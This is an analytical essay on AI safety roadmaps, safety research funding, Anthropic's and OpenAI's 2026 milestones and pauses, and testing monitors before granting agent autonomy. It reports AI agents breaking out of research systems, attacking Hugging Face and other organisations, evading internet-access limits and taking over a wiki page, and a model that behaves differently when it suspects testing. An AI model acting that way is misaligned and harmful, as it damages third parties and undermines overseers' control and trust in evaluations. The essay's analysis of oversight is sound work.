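Some of these entries are generous. China's goal of being able to assess and control AI security by 2025 counts as a partial safety milestone, although the planners did not explain how to tell whether they had reached it. In the American roadmap, the Computing Community Consortium treated reliability largely as part of building better systems, and mentioned "AI safety engineering" as one of several new subjects that universities should encourage students to study.

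The imbalance is clearest in OpenAI's targets, which include a date for an automated AI researcher but none for knowing how to keep one under control. OpenAI admits in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". It promises to slow down or stop if it finds an unacceptable risk, but the document does not define one.

### Agreement without deadlines

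The first Singapore meeting, in April 2025, had more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorted the research it called for into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. By the second meeting, in May 2026, misuse and malfunctions had become common enough that the organisers added a fourth area, preparing society for when safeguards fail.

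The contributors in 2026 included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Such broad agreement gives funders in rival countries a common list. Bengio and colleagues also argue that competitors lose little by sharing some safety research, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. A shared roadmap could help with such work, where the companies mostly want the same thing.

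The stated purpose of the 2026 meeting was to encourage enough investment for safety research to keep pace with capabilities. Bengio and colleagues write that investment in capabilities is still outpacing safety efforts. But their list has no dates or budgets, so nobody can use it to check whether the gap is closing.

Research deadlines would close only some of the gaps. According to Bengio and colleagues, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They consider the science of preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse comparatively mature, and think the main things missing are common standards, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. A deadline for companies to adopt the methods would help more there than a research milestone. Research milestones would be more useful for models that recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour,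 because researchers still need better ways to test such models.

### Anthropic's safety deadlines

Anthropic hopes that publishing its goals will act as a "forcing function", making departments that do not normally report to each other work towards the same date. It also keeps a public log of goals it has met, moved or dropped. The main ones stood as follows after an update on 19 October 2026:

| Goal | Target date | Status |
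|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks on its own safeguards that find more than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Declared complete early |
| Prototype of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | Declared broadly achieved |
| Fully automated investigations of misuse | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
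| Major improvements across many areas of security | 1 July 2027 | Open |
| Measures to keep its Claude models in line with their "constitution" | None left | Retired |

The goal Anthropic met early is a good example of a measurable safety milestone. The company had paid outside testers to find ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. It then tested an automated system on the same eight questions against three generations of filters, for a total of 24 combinations. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, while the human testers took weeks or months.

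Anthropic did less well on its alignment goal. It had planned to check a representative sample of its training material against the constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. It stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. It also admits that it tested its arguments for Claude's safety less extensively than planned. It is reconsidering which alignment goals would be useful, and for now promises only to keep the published constitution up to date.

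Anthropic's own forecast makes these dates tight. It thinks its systems could plausibly automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the broadest security goal is not due until July, and the only dated alignment goals are updates to the constitution. In May, Anthropic also doubted that it could isolate its research networks within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

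Safety work can be delayed for reasons other than neglect. Anthropic postponed its secure-environment prototype so that staff could work on security improvements it considered more valuable. It has promised to try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them. However, Anthropic sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides whether a change is justified, so outsiders have to rely heavily on its judgement.

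### The promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, introduced the roadmap and removed a stronger promise. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if a model became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

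In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That adds little, because any company can choose to stop its own work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists what Anthropic still promises to do regardless of its rivals. For example, it will at least maintain its current protections when its models cross its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Once its models can automate research, it promises to "pursue" the relevant roadmap goals, but not to meet them first.

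The best argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, as in the release game between two developers. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure could also mislead governments into thinking they need not regulate. But the new policy removes the old promise in a close race, when it mattered most because a company is most tempted to skip safeguards.

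Other companies have also retreated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a July report in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. The institute wants stricter controls on AI, so the grades partly reflect its view of how much safety is enough.

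### Safety's share of research and money

Estimates of how much AI research concerns safety range from about 2 to 8 per cent, depending on what researchers count:

| Measure | Period | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | Very broad, including bias and explainability | About 2% |
| English-language AI articles | 2019–2024 | The same | Just under 3% (calculated below) |
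| Papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences | 2026 | Narrower: risks from advanced AI and misaligned systems | 8.3% |

The first figure comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. ETO found about 45,000 safety articles and estimated that annual output had grown by 312 per cent over the period. Safety's share of AI research stayed small because the rest of the field was growing too.

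ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes making image recognition more reliable in bad weather, but not using AI to detect break-ins to computer networks. Bengio and colleagues also define safety broadly, but their definition differs from ETO's because they count AI tools for cyber defence among their safety priorities.

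ETO's newer data imply that safety articles make up roughly 2.8 per cent of AI research. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024 and gives this as 21 per cent of the world total, which would be about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly 10 per cent of all AI research, which implies about 2 million articles altogether. ETO also improved its database between the two editions, which may account for some of the increase in safety's share.

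The conference figure comes from a count in which a language model classified papers by their titles and abstracts. It covers ICLR and ICML, two of the three leading machine-learning conferences, because the third had not yet taken place. In 2019 the share across all three was only 0.3 per cent. The conference figure is higher than ETO's, despite using a narrower definition of safety, because the conferences mostly publish research on AI methods. ETO's total includes a great many articles that apply AI to medicine and other fields, and few of those are about safety. The conference figure is also more recent, and safety research has been growing quickly.

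Important subjects can remain neglected even as the overall share rises. Since 2019 the three conferences have accepted 657 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, but only nine on control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model works against its operators. Many researchers publish work on control elsewhere, so the real imbalance is probably smaller.

Funding is harder to measure. Six philanthropic funders gave an estimated $540 million to AI safety in 2025, about $400 million of it from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private investment in AI in the United States that year at $285.9 billion, so the donations equalled about 0.2 per cent of that amount. The donation total includes whatever the funders classify as safety, including policy work and training, and may count some grants twice.

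The comparison leaves out safety spending by governments and AI companies, which could be much larger than the donations. But public money would probably not close the gap. Stanford HAI estimates that the US government spent about $20.4 billion on all AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Even if all of it had gone to safety, the total would equal only 7 per cent of one year's private investment.

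None of these shares shows whether safety work will be ready in time. An inexpensive safeguard might be enough for one system, while another might be unsafe even if half of its budget went to safety. Whether safety work will be ready depends more on the order in which the technologies arrive than on how much each one costs.

### Putting protective technology first

In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues argued that governments and researchers should influence the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. They called this principle differential technology development. Nick Bostrom had made a similar proposal two decades earlier.

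Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished several ways in which one technology can reduce the risk from another. Suppose an AI agent can break into computer networks. A monitor that keeps the agent inside its test environment makes it safer. Software that helps hospitals fix security weaknesses faster defends them against the agent. A simpler program that finds weaknesses but cannot exploit them might replace the agent for some purposes.

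How long the hospitals are exposed depends on the gap between the dates. If the agent will be ready in 24 months and the defences in 30, the hospitals will be exposed for six months. Delaying both projects by a year would leave the same gap. Finishing the defences six months sooner, or the agent six months later, would close it.

A roadmap can enforce this order by making a capability step depend on a safety test. In the following invented example, a company wants AI agents to run week-long research experiments without asking a person to approve each one:

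| Date | Capability step | Protective step |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agents run experiments that people approve individually | Engineers start building a monitor |
| July 2027 | No change | Outside testers attempt 300 forbidden actions, and the monitor must stop them all |
| October 2027, if the monitor passed | Agents may run week-long experiments without approval | Testers repeat the test for each new model |
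| January 2028, if it failed | No change | Engineers have repaired the monitor, and testers try 300 new actions |

A monitor that misses one forbidden action in 100 has only about a 5 per cent chance of stopping 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰). Stopping all 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100, if the testers' attempts resemble what a real agent would do. An agent that made thousands of attempts might still succeed several times, so the company would need other safeguards too.

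The test also gives the company's managers a reason to pay for safety work if they want the new capability soon. Suppose the monitor has a 60 per cent chance of passing each time and each failure delays the capability by six months. The average delay is then four months (0.4 ÷ 0.6 × 6). If hiring more engineers raised the chance to 80 per cent, the average delay would fall to a month and a half (0.2 ÷ 0.8 × 6).

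People at the company would also have a reason to make the test easier, so someone outside the company should set it in advance. The rule would hold back only the company that followed it, unless its rivals had to pass the same test.

This approach does not need an accurate forecast. If the agents were ready a year early, they would have to wait for the monitor, and if they were a year late, the monitor would be ready for them. Long-range forecasts have a poor record on dates, so this is a considerable advantage over a roadmap that lists safety and capability milestones side by side and depends on both arriving on time.

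### What made companies pause in 2026

The events of 2026 offer a test of whether companies delay capabilities when safety falls behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work, for the following reasons:

| Date | What the company did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI shut down a service used for training, then paused some training for two weeks | An incident: its agents had compromised its research systems and attacked Hugging Face |
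| 7 August | OpenAI restricted work on its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra | A test result: early evidence of critical hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Incidents: its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools | An incident: an agent had got around limits on its internet access |
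| September | OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A test result: the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits |

The August entry for Anthropic comes from its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The two September entries come from the Press Trust of India and a Reuters summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The Associated Press linked the September pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

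None of these decisions followed from a missed date in a roadmap. Anthropic's safety roadmap was in force throughout, but the pause does not appear in its change log. The 7 August restrictions came closest to following a planned trigger, because OpenAI had already defined a "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities.

The pauses show that companies will sometimes give up valuable training time. But a company that waits for an incident acts only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that other OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed the takeover. Dated goals could help indirectly. For example, if Anthropic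 completes its central records on time, it should be able to spot such behaviour sooner.

A partial pause may also move work elsewhere. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power OpenAI gave to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent in the training work it analysed. The amount for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. The other models may have been less dangerous, so the shift was not necessarily evasion. But if researchers can make similar progress on a model that the restrictions do not cover, a safety test for one model will do little to slow the company.

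Despite the summer's interruptions, OpenAI still met its September target by its own measurements. It had no equivalent safety milestone to report against.

### Whether AI can do the safety research

OpenAI replies that capability research can also improve safety, because an automated AI researcher could work on alignment. It expects more capable systems to help protect critical infrastructure and defend people against dangerous agents. Anthropic's automated attacks on its own filters support this argument.

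However, faster research does not necessarily change which technology arrives first. Suppose a new capability needs 24 months of research, and making it safe needs the same amount of research plus a year of hospital trials that nobody can speed up. The capability arrives after 24 months and the safeguards after 36. If AI doubles the speed of all the research, the capability arrives after 12 months and the safeguards after 24. The gap is still a year, and hospitals have a year less to prepare for it.

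The gap would close if the company used its AI researchers only for safety at first, because the safeguards would then take 24 months, the same time as the capability. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. It does not report how much of the agents' work was on safety. Publishing that figure would show whether automated research was changing the order in which safeguards and capabilities arrive or only speeding up both.

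Someone also has to check the AI's safety research. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies increasingly use AI to oversee other AI systems, including in safety tests, and that the people in charge may struggle to verify the results. OpenAI acknowledges that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. An automated researcher might therefore produce safety results faster as people become less able to tell whether they are correct.

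### Why safety milestones are harder to define

A developer can prove that an AI system has a capability by demonstrating it once. Proving that the system is safe requires showing that it will not do something harmful in situations nobody has tried yet, and even 300 successful tests leave room for a rare failure.

The system may also behave differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The model remarked so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of alignment. A roadmap that required the model to pass an alignment test by a set date would therefore have achieved very little.

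Stanford HAI reports that the standardised data needed to track progress over time does not exist for fairness, privacy or explainability. Improving safety may also reduce accuracy, and improving privacy may reduce fairness. A single safety score with a target date could therefore reward developers for improving whatever was easiest to measure.

These difficulties are a good reason to choose safety milestones carefully, but they don't justify omitting them. Capability milestones are often vague too, but OpenAI still set a date for its "research intern". Developers can at least set dates for steps outsiders can check, such as installing a monitor, giving independent testers access or running an agreed number of attacks on a safeguard.

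If nobody knows how to test a safeguard, a roadmap's first milestone can be to agree on a test. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* reports that Britain's Alan Turing Institute regards an AI "kill switch" as a metaphor, because engineers have not yet proved that one would work. Scientists still have to establish whether people can safely shut down a system already in use, and what evidence would show that the safeguards work. A government could set a date for publishing that standard of evidence and require developers to meet the standard before they release systems that may need an emergency shutdown.
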